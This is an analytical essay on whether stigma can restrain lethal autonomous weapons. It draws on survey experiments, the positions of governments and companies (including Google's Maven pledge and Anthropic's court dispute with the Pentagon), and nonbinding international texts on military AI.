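*Algorithmic Aversion?*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, reports an experiment on what opposition to autonomous weapons depends on. In June 2022, 999 American adults read a story about a UN-backed force fighting the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria. The force's commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village, and can use either a drone whose pilot decides what to hit or one whose computer program decides. Participants chose between the two drones, and the researchers varied what they were told about the risk of mistaking civilians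 for insurgents to see whether their answers changed.

| What participants learned about the risk | Share preferring the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| It is the same for both drones | about 13% |
| It is modestly lower for the autonomous drone | about 61% |
| It is much lower for the autonomous drone | about 66% |

Only the first share comes directly from the article. The others follow from its odds ratios, which compare two groups' odds of choosing the autonomous drone. Moving from equal risk to a modest advantage multiplied those odds by about ten. The further rise in the last row was small enough to be due to chance.

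Aversion to the autonomous drone was very strong until people heard that it made fewer mistakes, and then most preferred it. Part of the initial aversion came from assuming that it would make more. In a separate survey of 300 Americans who read the same story without figures, respondents put the risk of misidentification at about 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the piloted one. Telling participants that officers would be accountable for unlawful deaths made no significant difference.

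The results cast some doubt on Rosert and Sauer's expectation that dignity would appeal to the public because people react viscerally to these weapons. A month after the experiment, Rosendorf and colleagues asked 836 of the participants about dignity, partly by having them imagine a machine that carries out executions in prisons. Those who cared more about dignity were less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but many set that concern aside when the piloted drone was even modestly more error-prone. In another survey, of 1,037 Americans, 71 percent saw no difference in dignity between being killed by an autonomous drone and being killed by a piloted one.

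Some of the aversion seems to be moral. In that last survey, 41 percent thought killing by a computer program was less ethical than killing by a pilot, though most did not connect this with dignity. About a third of participants still chose the pilot when the autonomous drone was much safer for civilians. "Only a human should decide to kill" may therefore be a better slogan than one about dignity, although it expresses much the same idea. Rosendorf and colleagues advise campaigners to combine the moral argument with warnings about accidents, which may win over more people now but will lose force if the machines improve.

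A single story about terrorists in Nigeria might exaggerate the shift, because people may care less about how terrorists die. The same three researchers and Anja Dahlmann tested this with an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, summarised in Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* Information about the risk of mistakes had similar effects in all four countries, and the type of enemy, a terrorist group or an aggressive state, made no significant difference. Chinese participants were the most supportive of using autonomous weapons overall.

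A weapon can carry a stigma even if it is accurate. In *Too Brutal for War*, Herzog (2026) reports an experiment in which Americans judged military strikes that varied at random in weapon, effectiveness and expected civilian deaths. The expected deaths mattered most, but the type of weapon also affected people's judgements. This gives campaigners a reason to seek a ban before people get used to autonomous weapons. It is less clear that a treaty can create such a stigma for a weapon that people cannot recognise by sight.

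### When a rival has the weapon

Fear of falling behind also changes people's minds. *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016) describes two survey experiments with Americans. Support for developing autonomous weapons rose when people heard that other countries or armed groups were developing them. People were also more willing to use the weapons if this would protect American troops.

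Charli Carpenter, a political scientist whose 2013 survey found 55 percent of Americans opposed to autonomous weapons, objected that Horowitz had tested only scenarios that favoured them. In *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), she argued that a fair study would also have mentioned civilian deaths, malfunctioning robots and the danger of more frequent wars. Horowitz responded in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that plain questions are biased too, because someone who dislikes all weapons will also oppose autonomous ones. Both criticisms are reasonable. Horowitz's experiments are good evidence that opinion can shift in favour of the weapons, but they cannot show where it would settle after a public debate in which people heard both sides.

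A Gallup poll of 3,128 Americans in spring 2025 found a similar effect. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 39 percent supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48 percent opposed it. Asked to suppose that other countries had developed such weapons first, 53 percent were in favour and 32 percent against. The share who strongly supported building the weapons roughly doubled, to 25 percent, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025).

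Americans may want a treaty even if they would build the weapons without one. CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, gave Americans arguments for and against a treaty banning the development of lethal autonomous weapons. Majorities of 60 to 64 percent found the opposing arguments convincing, including that restraint could give enemies an advantage. Yet 74 percent ended up favouring the United States working for the treaty, with hardly any difference between the parties.

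These findings are compatible because a treaty that rivals join would restrain them too. The proposal in the Maryland survey included an international agency to enforce the ban. Campaigners can expect much less support for a treaty without Russia or inspectors. Americans would then be in the situation Gallup described, where a majority wanted their own country to have the weapons.

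## Which governments and companies can be shamed

Most Americans would want their country to have autonomous weapons if a rival had them, so public opinion at home may not stop a government that thinks it is in a race. Stigma also works only if a weapon's holders care about being condemned. The main holders of autonomous weapons are the United States, Russia, Israel and China, along with the companies that supply their armed forces.

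Few governments openly oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards 2026) quotes Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots, who puts the number at about a dozen, including the United States, Israel and Russia. Kmentt complained in early 2025 that the Geneva talks got very little public attention and that hardly anyone criticised the states blocking them. Journalists have since begun to name those states, which should be easy to single out because they are so few. Le Poidevin (2026) named two in the headline *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, published on the first day of the November 2026 review conference. Both still opposed a binding treaty when the conference ended.

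### What the four governments say and build

American officials have become much less apologetic about autonomous weapons. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes Secretary Pete Hegseth promising "Maximum lethality, not tepid legality" when the Trump administration renamed the Department of Defense the Department of War in September 2025. In its National Security Strategy, the administration vowed that the United States would dominate autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the armed forces to remove bureaucratic barriers to AI and to use AI agents for everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

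Russia rejects the campaign's central value, human control. A Russian diplomat said in a UN debate in May 2023 that he understood many delegations put human control first, but that for Russia "the priorities are somewhat different". Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and choose targets by itself. Ukraine has an interest in making its enemy look reckless, but the claim fits what Russian diplomats say.

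Israel has had a weapon of this kind for decades. The Harpy, a flying bomb on sale since the 1990s, searches for enemy radars and dives into them. Israel's use of AI in Gaza is harder to classify. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2024 that officers spent about twenty seconds checking some of the people a program called Lavender had marked as targets. The army disputed the magazine's account of the program. If an officer approved each attack, Israel can say no autonomous weapon was involved, however brief the check.

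China comes closest to agreeing with the campaigners. In April 2018 it told the CCW that it wanted a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. It also defines these weapons so narrowly that the ban may not cover any that exist. Researchers at Georgetown University examined thousands of the Chinese armed forces' procurement requests since 2022 and, according to Hiebert, found prototypes of AI that could pilot combat vehicles and identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. The researchers also suggest that Chinese leaders want automation partly because they distrust their own officers, many of whom they have purged. Automation would let the leaders rely less on those officers even if other countries disapproved.

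### How governments deflect the charge

Sauer and Reveraert drew up their list of responses to stigma for nuclear weapons, but it describes these governments well too.

The American, Russian and Israeli governments have all argued that the existing laws of war are enough. This is rejection, because they accept that unlawful killing is disgraceful but deny that autonomous weapons necessarily involve it. The argument is legally respectable, since those laws apply to every weapon. But the Pentagon evidently thought its own staff needed more guidance, because its directive on autonomous weapons adds requirements for human judgement and senior review that no treaty imposes. This weakens the American government's argument that other countries don't need more specific rules.

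Another reply is that autonomous weapons may spare civilians. The United States circulated a paper in Geneva in 2018 on the humanitarian benefits of autonomy in weapons. This is counter-stigmatisation, because it presents the weapon as the humane choice and implies that a ban would lead to more deaths. This reply probably persuades the public most, given how many Americans in Rosendorf and colleagues' experiment switched to the autonomous drone once they heard that it made fewer mistakes. But armies have published little battlefield evidence that their own systems make fewer mistakes.

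Hegseth takes pride in lethality itself. If an official promises accuracy, campaigners could embarrass him by showing that a weapon kills the wrong people. An official who presents legal caution as weakness is harder to embarrass, and his supporters may even see the criticism as a reason to back him.

Governments also say their rivals will not stop, an argument Sauer and Reveraert would call evasion. Kmentt answers that the rules under discussion in Geneva would prohibit only weapons that armies cannot use lawfully, and that the military advantage of a weapon beyond human control is unclear at best. He adds that a state that waits for every other state to agree is accepting weapons it believes are illegal, for itself or its enemies.

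His point about military advantage is convincing for weapons that attack indiscriminately, because no commander wants a drone that might attack her own troops. It is less convincing for weapons that work reasonably well. In Transformer, Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute lists what armies hope to gain by removing the operator: a weapon that resists jamming, makes up for a shortage of soldiers and, if cheap enough, is expendable. A strict requirement for human control would limit some of these advantages, which would matter to a country short of soldiers.

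China avoids a meaningful ban by supporting one on terms that would require it to give up almost nothing. But if it did not care about its reputation at all, it would have no reason to support even an empty ban. Beijing may want credit with the many developing countries that favour a treaty. If so, those countries could ask it to accept a definition that covers real weapons, and its answer would show how much it is willing to give up for their good opinion.

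### Does stigma press hardest on democracies?

Stigma depends on people who can criticise a government in public and get it to respond. Democracies have opposition parties, independent newspapers, and engineers who can refuse a military contract and explain why on television. A Chinese engineer who did the same would have far less protection. Critics of bans therefore object that a campaign could restrain the United States and its allies but not their rivals. Williams has the same fear about nuclear disarmament.

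How much this matters depends on what the democracy would give up. Suppose a country's voters persuade it to have a person approve every target, which delays each attack by ten seconds. The delay hardly matters when attacking a parked lorry, but a ship may have only ten seconds to stop an approaching missile, which is one reason campaigners would allow defensive guns to fire on their own. The objection is strongest for weapons that must react as quickly but also attack people, such as drones fighting other drones over a front line full of soldiers.

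Supporters of a ban can reply that democracies are supposed to be open to moral argument. If a democracy had to ignore its citizens' objections whenever a dictatorship ignored its own, the dictatorship would in effect be setting the democracy's policy. Democracies also accept other limits that their enemies break, such as the prohibition on torturing prisoners. Kmentt argues that delay is against democracies' long-term interests, because these weapons will be much harder to control once they have spread.

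This is a good reason to let campaigners make their case, but it doesn't show that they should win. Voters can listen to the arguments against autonomous weapons and still decide to build them. The objection also depends on democratic governments giving way under pressure, but the two democracies among the four main holders have not. So far, public pressure in democracies has affected companies more clearly than defence ministries.

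### Google and the robot makers

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out objects in drone video. Google supplied some of the software. When its employees found out in early 2018, several thousand signed a letter saying the company should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, though it said it would keep working with the armed forces in other areas.

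The Maven protest worked because Google depended on its staff. AI researchers were scarce, competitors wanted to hire them, and the contract was tiny compared with Google's advertising revenue. These employees already thought of themselves as people who did not build weapons, so they shared the critics' values, which Adler-Nissen thinks shaming requires.

Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025, six years and eight months after making it. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement. He had signed a pledge in 2018 not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. The announcement cited global competition for leadership in AI, said that democracies should lead, and called on companies to work with governments on AI that supports national security. It combined pride in serving democracies with concern about rivals,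 much as governments do. Google's employees had also lost some of their leverage by then. In April 2024, the company dismissed about fifty people over protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

The protest changed what Google did for several years, but the Pentagon found other suppliers for Maven. The software company Palantir took over much of the work, and its Maven Smart System is now a major American military planning platform. By early 2026 the system relied partly on Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to assess intelligence and plan strikes, according to press reports that Hiebert cites.

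In October 2022 six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics, Clearpath Robotics and the Chinese firm Unitree, pledged not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots or help others do so. They had little to lose by pledging, since they mostly sell to factories, researchers and inspectors, and a robot dog with a gun would be bad publicity. The pledge was also hard to enforce once a robot had been sold. In 2024 Chinese soldiers took robot dogs carrying rifles to an exercise in Cambodia. Observers thought some of them were Unitree's, and the company said it did not sell to the military. Both could be true, because anyone can buy such a robot through a dealer and bolt a rifle to it.

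### Anthropic's refusal

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is a harder test, because the government tried to force the company to give up its limits on how Claude, its AI model, could be used. The fullest public account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed Claude's use in offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or see how the Pentagon was using the model.

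In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them, and gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he threatened to label it a security risk or invoke a law that could compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" accept.

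On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and his department then formally designated it a "supply chain risk". According to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026), the Pentagon made the designation under two laws, so the company had to challenge it in two courts.

The courts have reached opposite conclusions. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising its views on AI, and that officials had wanted to make "a public example" of the company. But she wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

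On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of the company's opinions (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. They also accepted that an overly constrained model might fail during a military operation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Lin had found no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a model after handing it over.

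On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree. Meanwhile, the remaining designation keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's information systems, including those contractors run for it. Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans, which covered federal agencies and contractors' other dealings with the company.

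### A government can stigmatise restraint

The limits that Anthropic refused to drop came from its own policy. No treaty applied to the company, and nobody shamed it into refusing. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake would be. The company also told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its founding purpose. The reliability argument would weaken as the models improved, so Anthropic's refusal is not a permanent objection to lethal autonomous weapons.

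The stigma in this case came mostly from the government and met all four parts of Link and Phelan's definition. The government officially labeled Anthropic under a law that Congress had written with hostile saboteurs in mind. Trump called Anthropic a "woke company", and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal" and said its stance was incompatible with American principles. The company then lost government business. The Pentagon also had the power that Link and Phelan consider essential to stigma, because it controlled contracts that Anthropic and its customers wanted.

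The label could do serious damage. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company also warned investors in its share prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits ended, and that customers might delay or decide against purchases. A company has reason to exaggerate harm in court and to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so these statements don't show how much Anthropic lost. The government pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen during the dispute. Lin answered that her earlier order had kept the worst measures from taking effect.

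Hegseth and Trump had a serious democratic argument that elected leaders, not technology executives, should decide how the armed forces fight. Amodei agreed in his public statement that military decisions belong to the government. But a supplier that declines a job leaves the government free to hire someone else, and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon switch. The argument would be stronger if no other company could do the work, because a refusal would then amount to a veto.

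The docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, a group of investors, retired military officers and Catholic theologians. This is some evidence that staff and investors will defend a company that limits military uses of its products. It is weaker evidence that they oppose autonomous weapons, because many signatories may have been objecting to the company's punishment. The brief from the OpenAI and Google employees is the strongest evidence, since they worked for Anthropic's competitors and signed in a personal capacity.

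### How long company restraint lasts

Google kept its pledge for almost seven years and dropped it without any public threat from the government. Anthropic was still defending its two limits in court about eight months after Hegseth's threat of February 2026, although it had already given up most of its other restrictions. These cases suggest that government pressure does not always end a company's restraint quickly, and that a company may abandon a pledge without such pressure once its market and staff have changed. Two cases are too few to establish how long company restraint usually lasts.

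Anthropic also had help from its many customers outside government and from a judge who suspended most of the measures within a month. Nobody knows whether it would have held out through a year of the full boycott. A smaller firm that depended on defence contracts could go bankrupt before its case reached a judge, and a company in Russia or China could not count on an independent court.

Even when a company's restraint lasts, it may have little effect on the weapons. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day the government blacklisted Anthropic, and Elon Musk's xAI also began supplying its model. OpenAI's head of national security said the Pentagon could use its models only through the cloud, so they could not run inside a weapon. Amodei dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. The head of OpenAI's robotics team resigned in protest within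 days, but the agreement stood. By June, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026).

A campaign that relies on companies therefore has to persuade nearly all the capable ones. Suppose six companies could build the software for an autonomous drone, and each has a 90 percent chance of refusing for a year. If they decide independently, the chance that all six refuse is only about 53 percent. In reality, one company's refusal can encourage employees at the others to protest, but it also makes the contract more valuable to whoever accepts it. Luke Barnes, a researcher at New York University whom Hiebert quotes, warned that rewarding the first company to cross an ethical line would start a "race to the bottom".

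Stigma can also change who works where. Engineers who object to weapons may leave a company that makes them or never apply, leaving colleagues who are comfortable with the work or proud of it. Hiebert notes that the dispute has helped defence start-ups that want to put AI directly into weapons. Their employees joined to do that, their investors expect it, and their main customer is the Pentagon. Outside disapproval will probably affect such a company much less than it affected Google in 2018.

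The Pentagon has also made pledges by individual companies harder to keep. Hegseth's January memo requires every contract for AI services to permit "any lawful use", so a supplier that wants to rule out autonomous weapons must get an exception from the department or give up the business. But the clause covers only lawful uses, so campaigners can also try to change the law. If Congress required human control over attacks on people, the limit would apply to every supplier, and no company would lose a contract to a less scrupulous competitor by insisting on it.

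## Narrow rules major powers accept and broad bans they reject

A law requiring human control would apply to every American supplier, but the government would first have to agree to limit itself. The argument from stigma assumes, as its fourth premise, that a holder's loss of standing can outweigh the value of what it would have to give up. Nobody can measure either directly, but governments reveal something about both when they sign one rule and refuse another.

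Most international texts on military AI contain narrow use rules, which restrict a particular use and leave the technology lawful. States that have the technology should find these rules the easiest to accept, because even a small gain in reputation makes it worth signing a rule that requires them to give up almost nothing. The United States and China both accepted such rules in 2023 and 2024. In February 2026, however, both declined a non-binding text that would have required very little of them.

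### One sentence about nuclear launch

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is the clearest limit on military AI that the two countries have stated together.

The agreement between Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons was a political statement, so it has no legal force. The two leaders did not define human control, and neither country can inspect the other's command systems. Biden conceded nothing new, because the United States had committed in 2022 to keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. China had not publicly made such a commitment before.

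The sentence covers only the final decision. Suppose a country uses AI to interpret its satellite data, and the software reports an incoming attack with high confidence. A president with ten minutes to respond may order a launch based on that report. A human has made the decision, as the statement requires, but the software supplied almost all the reasons for it.

Biden left office nine weeks later, and his successor has no obligation to keep to the statement. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly still cited it when urging other governments to make similar declarations.

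### Why no nuclear-armed state voted for human control

The Assembly cited the statement in its 2025 resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. In the resolution, the Assembly demanded that states maintain human control and oversight over the "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons" until they have eliminated the weapons. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. Although the resolution uses the word "demands", it is not binding.

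A resolution demanding human control of nuclear weapons passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a paper from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, records that the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted no, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. The United States and China had affirmed human control in Lima a year earlier, but neither voted for the resolution.

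This is partly because the resolution covers much more. Biden and Xi had spoken about one decision, whereas the Assembly asked for control over the whole system that detects attacks, prepares options and transmits orders. Armed forces may want AI in that system because it can process warning data faster than people. According to RSIS, the American, British and French governments objected that the text left out AI's possible benefits for nuclear command, and China's reasons were similar. The resolution does mention benefits, but only for verifying disarmament.

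The difference in scope explains the British and French votes less well. Both governments already had a policy of keeping humans involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", and "informing" seems to cover early warning. They may have disliked the preamble, in which the Assembly called the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use and said reducing risks is no substitute for disarmament. That is a guess, since RSIS doesn't report any government objecting to the preamble.

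Other governments objected to the forum or to gaps in the text. Russia said it was premature to discuss the subject in the Assembly before the nuclear-armed states had discussed it among themselves. Pakistan thought the resolution ignored risks outside command systems, as well as differences in how nuclear-armed states manage and disclose theirs.

RSIS suggests that the opponents wanted to stop even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. If so, they care somewhat about what the majority says. But they also voted openly against human control of nuclear weapons, which suggests they didn't expect doing so to damage their reputations much.

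### The American declaration

In February 2023 the United States proposed a *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Its endorsers agree that armed forces should review the legality of AI weapons, test them, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding, and by the end of 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but Russia and China had not.

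The first version also called for human control over actions critical to nuclear decisions, in nearly the same words as British and French policy. The United States dropped that sentence from the final version of November 2023.

An army has its own reasons to do most of what remains, since an untested weapon endangers the soldiers who use it. Creutz reads the declaration as a sign that the United States did not want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. That would not make the declaration insincere, because a government can want both responsible practice and freedom from treaties. But the declaration's present value is doubtful because the Trump administration has since opposed even weaker texts.

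In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI in general by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The resolution arranged informal exchanges in Geneva where governments could share their views. According to the United Nations, the United States voted against it, while China neither opposed it nor abstained. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American objection that the resolution risked "creating a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. The resolution itself set no limit on any weapon, so the delegation was objecting to where the talks might lead.

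### Three summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023 to bring together governments, companies and researchers. Each summit has ended with a non-binding text that governments can endorse.

In The Hague in 2023, more than 50 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a "Call to Action". More than 60 endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul the following year, but China declined. The blueprint called for human involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. Two months after the Seoul meeting, Xi accepted the narrower sentence in Lima. China may have objected to the breadth of the Seoul wording, or it may have declined for other reasons.

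The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration of 20 principles on the closing day. The principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment and testing. Governments were also to share information about their national oversight "where consistent with national security". In the declaration, REAIM (2026), the signatories say it is time to put the earlier principles into practice and "invite all stakeholders, as applicable" to take part.

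The United States and China did not sign the REAIM text, and Hiebert names Russia and Israel among the other military powers that refused. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) notes that it was the first such text that neither superpower supported.

Some governments signed later. *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Foreign Ministry, 2026) lists 45 endorsers, including the nuclear-armed states Britain, France and Pakistan. Ukraine is on the list even though it is at war. Finland is also on the list, but Poland and the three Baltic states, which left the Mine Ban Treaty along with Finland, are not.

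The text had become weaker on nuclear weapons. An expert commission advising the summits had recommended a legally binding agreement on human control over decisions to authorise nuclear use. RSIS notes that the summit text left this out, along with proposals for a permanent dialogue and a network of experts. Britain and France had voted against the Assembly's resolution on nuclear command two months earlier, so the omission probably made the text easier for them to endorse.

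None of these texts is legally binding. The last column of the table is a judgement about what a government would lose by following each one.

| Text | What it asks for | Who accepted it | Military advantage given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China statement, 2024 | Humans decide whether to use nuclear weapons | The United States and China | Almost none, unless a government wants automatic launch |
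| American declaration, 2023 | Legal review, testing, training and a way to switch systems off | 58 states by the end of 2024, without China or Russia | Little, mainly some speed in fielding new systems |
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | Responsible use of military AI in general | More than 50 states, with the United States and China | None |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | More detailed principles, including human involvement in nuclear decisions | More than 60 states, with the United States but without China | Little, perhaps some use of AI in nuclear warning |
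| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | Human responsibility, chains of command, testing and some sharing of information | 45 states, without the United States, China, Russia or Israel | Little |
| Assembly resolution on nuclear command, 2025 | Human control and oversight of the whole command system | 118 states, none of them nuclear-armed | Possibly some speed in warning and planning |
| Assembly resolution on military AI, 2025 | Informal talks | 167 states, without the United States, Russia or Israel | None |

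Up to the end of 2024, the record is roughly consistent with holders simply weighing military limits against reputation, accepting texts that would constrain their armed forces little and refusing those that would constrain them heavily. The American refusals of 2025 and 2026 do not fit this pattern, because two of the three texts the United States turned down would have constrained its armed forces little or not at all.

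### What nuclear-armed states have signed

Over a longer period, the nuclear powers have shown the same preference for narrow rules. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In 1996 all five recognised nuclear powers signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids every nuclear explosion. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the 2017 ban on possession.

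These governments valued testing less than having the weapons. By 1996 the United States had carried out more than a thousand tests and could use the data in computer simulations. A test ban also made it harder for newcomers to catch up, which was partly why India refused to sign. When India blocked consensus in the Geneva negotiations, supporters took the treaty text to the General Assembly, where a majority adopted it.

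France's last tests are perhaps the best nuclear evidence for the fourth premise. In June 1995 President Chirac announced up to eight nuclear tests in French Polynesia. Riots broke out in Tahiti, Pacific governments protested, and consumers in several countries boycotted French wine. France stopped after six tests, in January 1996, signed the test ban that September and dismantled its Pacific test site. Disgrace may well have shortened the series, but Chirac also said that France had obtained the data it needed. France gave up testing after it had become less useful, and it kept its warheads.

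China had carried out only 45 tests when it signed, so it gave up more than the United States did. Neither country has ratified the treaty, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. These missing ratifications have kept the treaty from entering into force, yet in the 25 years after India and Pakistan tested in 1998, North Korea was the only country to openly explode a nuclear device. A rule can therefore influence governments without binding them, but it remains vulnerable. In October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, although his energy secretary said this did not mean nuclear explosions.

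Nuclear-armed states have also endorsed a norm against using the weapons. In January 2022 the five recognised nuclear powers declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". That November the G20, which includes six nuclear-armed states, called it inadmissible to use nuclear weapons or threaten to use them. Governments that believe in deterrence can easily endorse such statements. Russia endorsed both, and in 2024 it widened the conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons.

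### Do narrow rules lead to broader ones?

Governments that want rules on autonomous weapons disagree about whether to accept small steps. Blanchard writes in Transformer that some policymakers think overly modest rules will use up the chance for meaningful ones, while others think even non-binding guidance is worthwhile because it can influence behaviour and lay a foundation for later law. Blanchard leans towards the second view and suggests that "something might be better than nothing".

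Chemical weapons are the strongest precedent for small steps. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited using them in war but allowed states to produce and store them. Governments banned biological weapons completely in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993, citing the protocol in both treaties. By then the great powers had come to see limited military value in these weapons, which may explain the bans better than the protocol does. They had also kept large chemical arsenals for much of the time since 1925.

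The 1963 test ban supports both positions. Its signatories stated in the preamble that they sought to end all tests, and negotiators completed a treaty to do that in 1996. But the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before, testing underground as the treaty permitted. Fear of fallout had driven the protests of the 1950s, and much of the protest faded once most testing moved underground.

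Narrow rules could seriously weaken campaigns that rely on stigma. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty was well worth making because it protected people from fallout, but it also removed the harm that had made nuclear testing look disgraceful. A rule that confines autonomous weapons to careful uses could similarly prevent the worst attacks while making the remaining ones look respectable.

So far, nonbinding principles on autonomous weapons have not led to a treaty. In 2019 the CCW's members, including the United States and Russia, agreed on 11 guiding principles, which affirmed that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, seven years later, American and Russian opposition still left it unclear whether future measures would be binding. The principles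 gave later negotiators a starting point, but they have not made the main holders readier to accept a treaty. Those governments can also answer critics by pointing to the principles as proof that rules exist.

A weak rule may also help bring about a ban, because frustration with the CCW's 1996 protocol on mines helped start the negotiations to ban landmines. If the CCW produces a weak instrument on autonomous weapons in 2028, hesitant governments could either be satisfied with it or decide they need to negotiate elsewhere. Nobody has studied enough comparable cases to tell which is more likely.

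### Does a broad demand help the narrow ones?

Campaigners who ask for a complete ban can make a narrower proposal look moderate. Sociologists call this a radical flank effect. A government that rejects the nuclear ban treaty, for example, might look for another way to show that it takes the humanitarian concern seriously.

At the end of the treaty's review conference in December 2026, Melissa Parke of ICAN claimed that the conference had influenced nuclear powers that stayed away, the Associated Press reports. Britain had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests the week before, and France had just expanded its law on compensating test victims. The timing is consistent with her claim, but veterans in both countries had campaigned for decades, and the original French law dates from 2010, seven years before the treaty. Even if the conference led the two governments to act sooner,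 both measures concerned past tests, and neither government gave up anything it could use in a war.

Supporters of the treaty also point to the G20's statement on nuclear threats, which came five months after the treaty's members condemned all such threats at their first meeting. But Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine that year gave the other G20 governments a strong reason to speak out even without the treaty.

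Attaching a broad demand to a narrow one can also lead states that hold a weapon to reject the narrow one. The UN General Assembly's resolution on nuclear command may be an example. Its preamble tied human control to disarmament, so a yes vote also endorsed total elimination, which none of the nine nuclear-armed states was likely to do. The stated objections concerned other things, so it is impossible to tell whether any of the nine would have supported the resolution without its preamble.

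The American objection to the resolution on military AI is more direct evidence. The United States opposed informal talks because it saw them as the start of a path to global control. This is a problem for supporters of small steps, who tell impatient campaigners that modest rules lead to stronger ones. A government that does not want the stronger rules can refuse the modest ones for that same reason.

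A calculation with invented numbers shows how a government could reasonably think this way. Suppose that signing a set of principles would not limit its armed forces and would improve its reputation by an amount it values at $100 million. But the government believes that signing adds a one-in-ten chance of having to accept a later treaty, which would cost it $5 billion in lost military advantage. The expected cost of signing is then $500 million, which is more than the benefit, so the government refuses. Campaigners could change the result by promising that the principles will not lead to a treaty, but then they would have less reason to want them.

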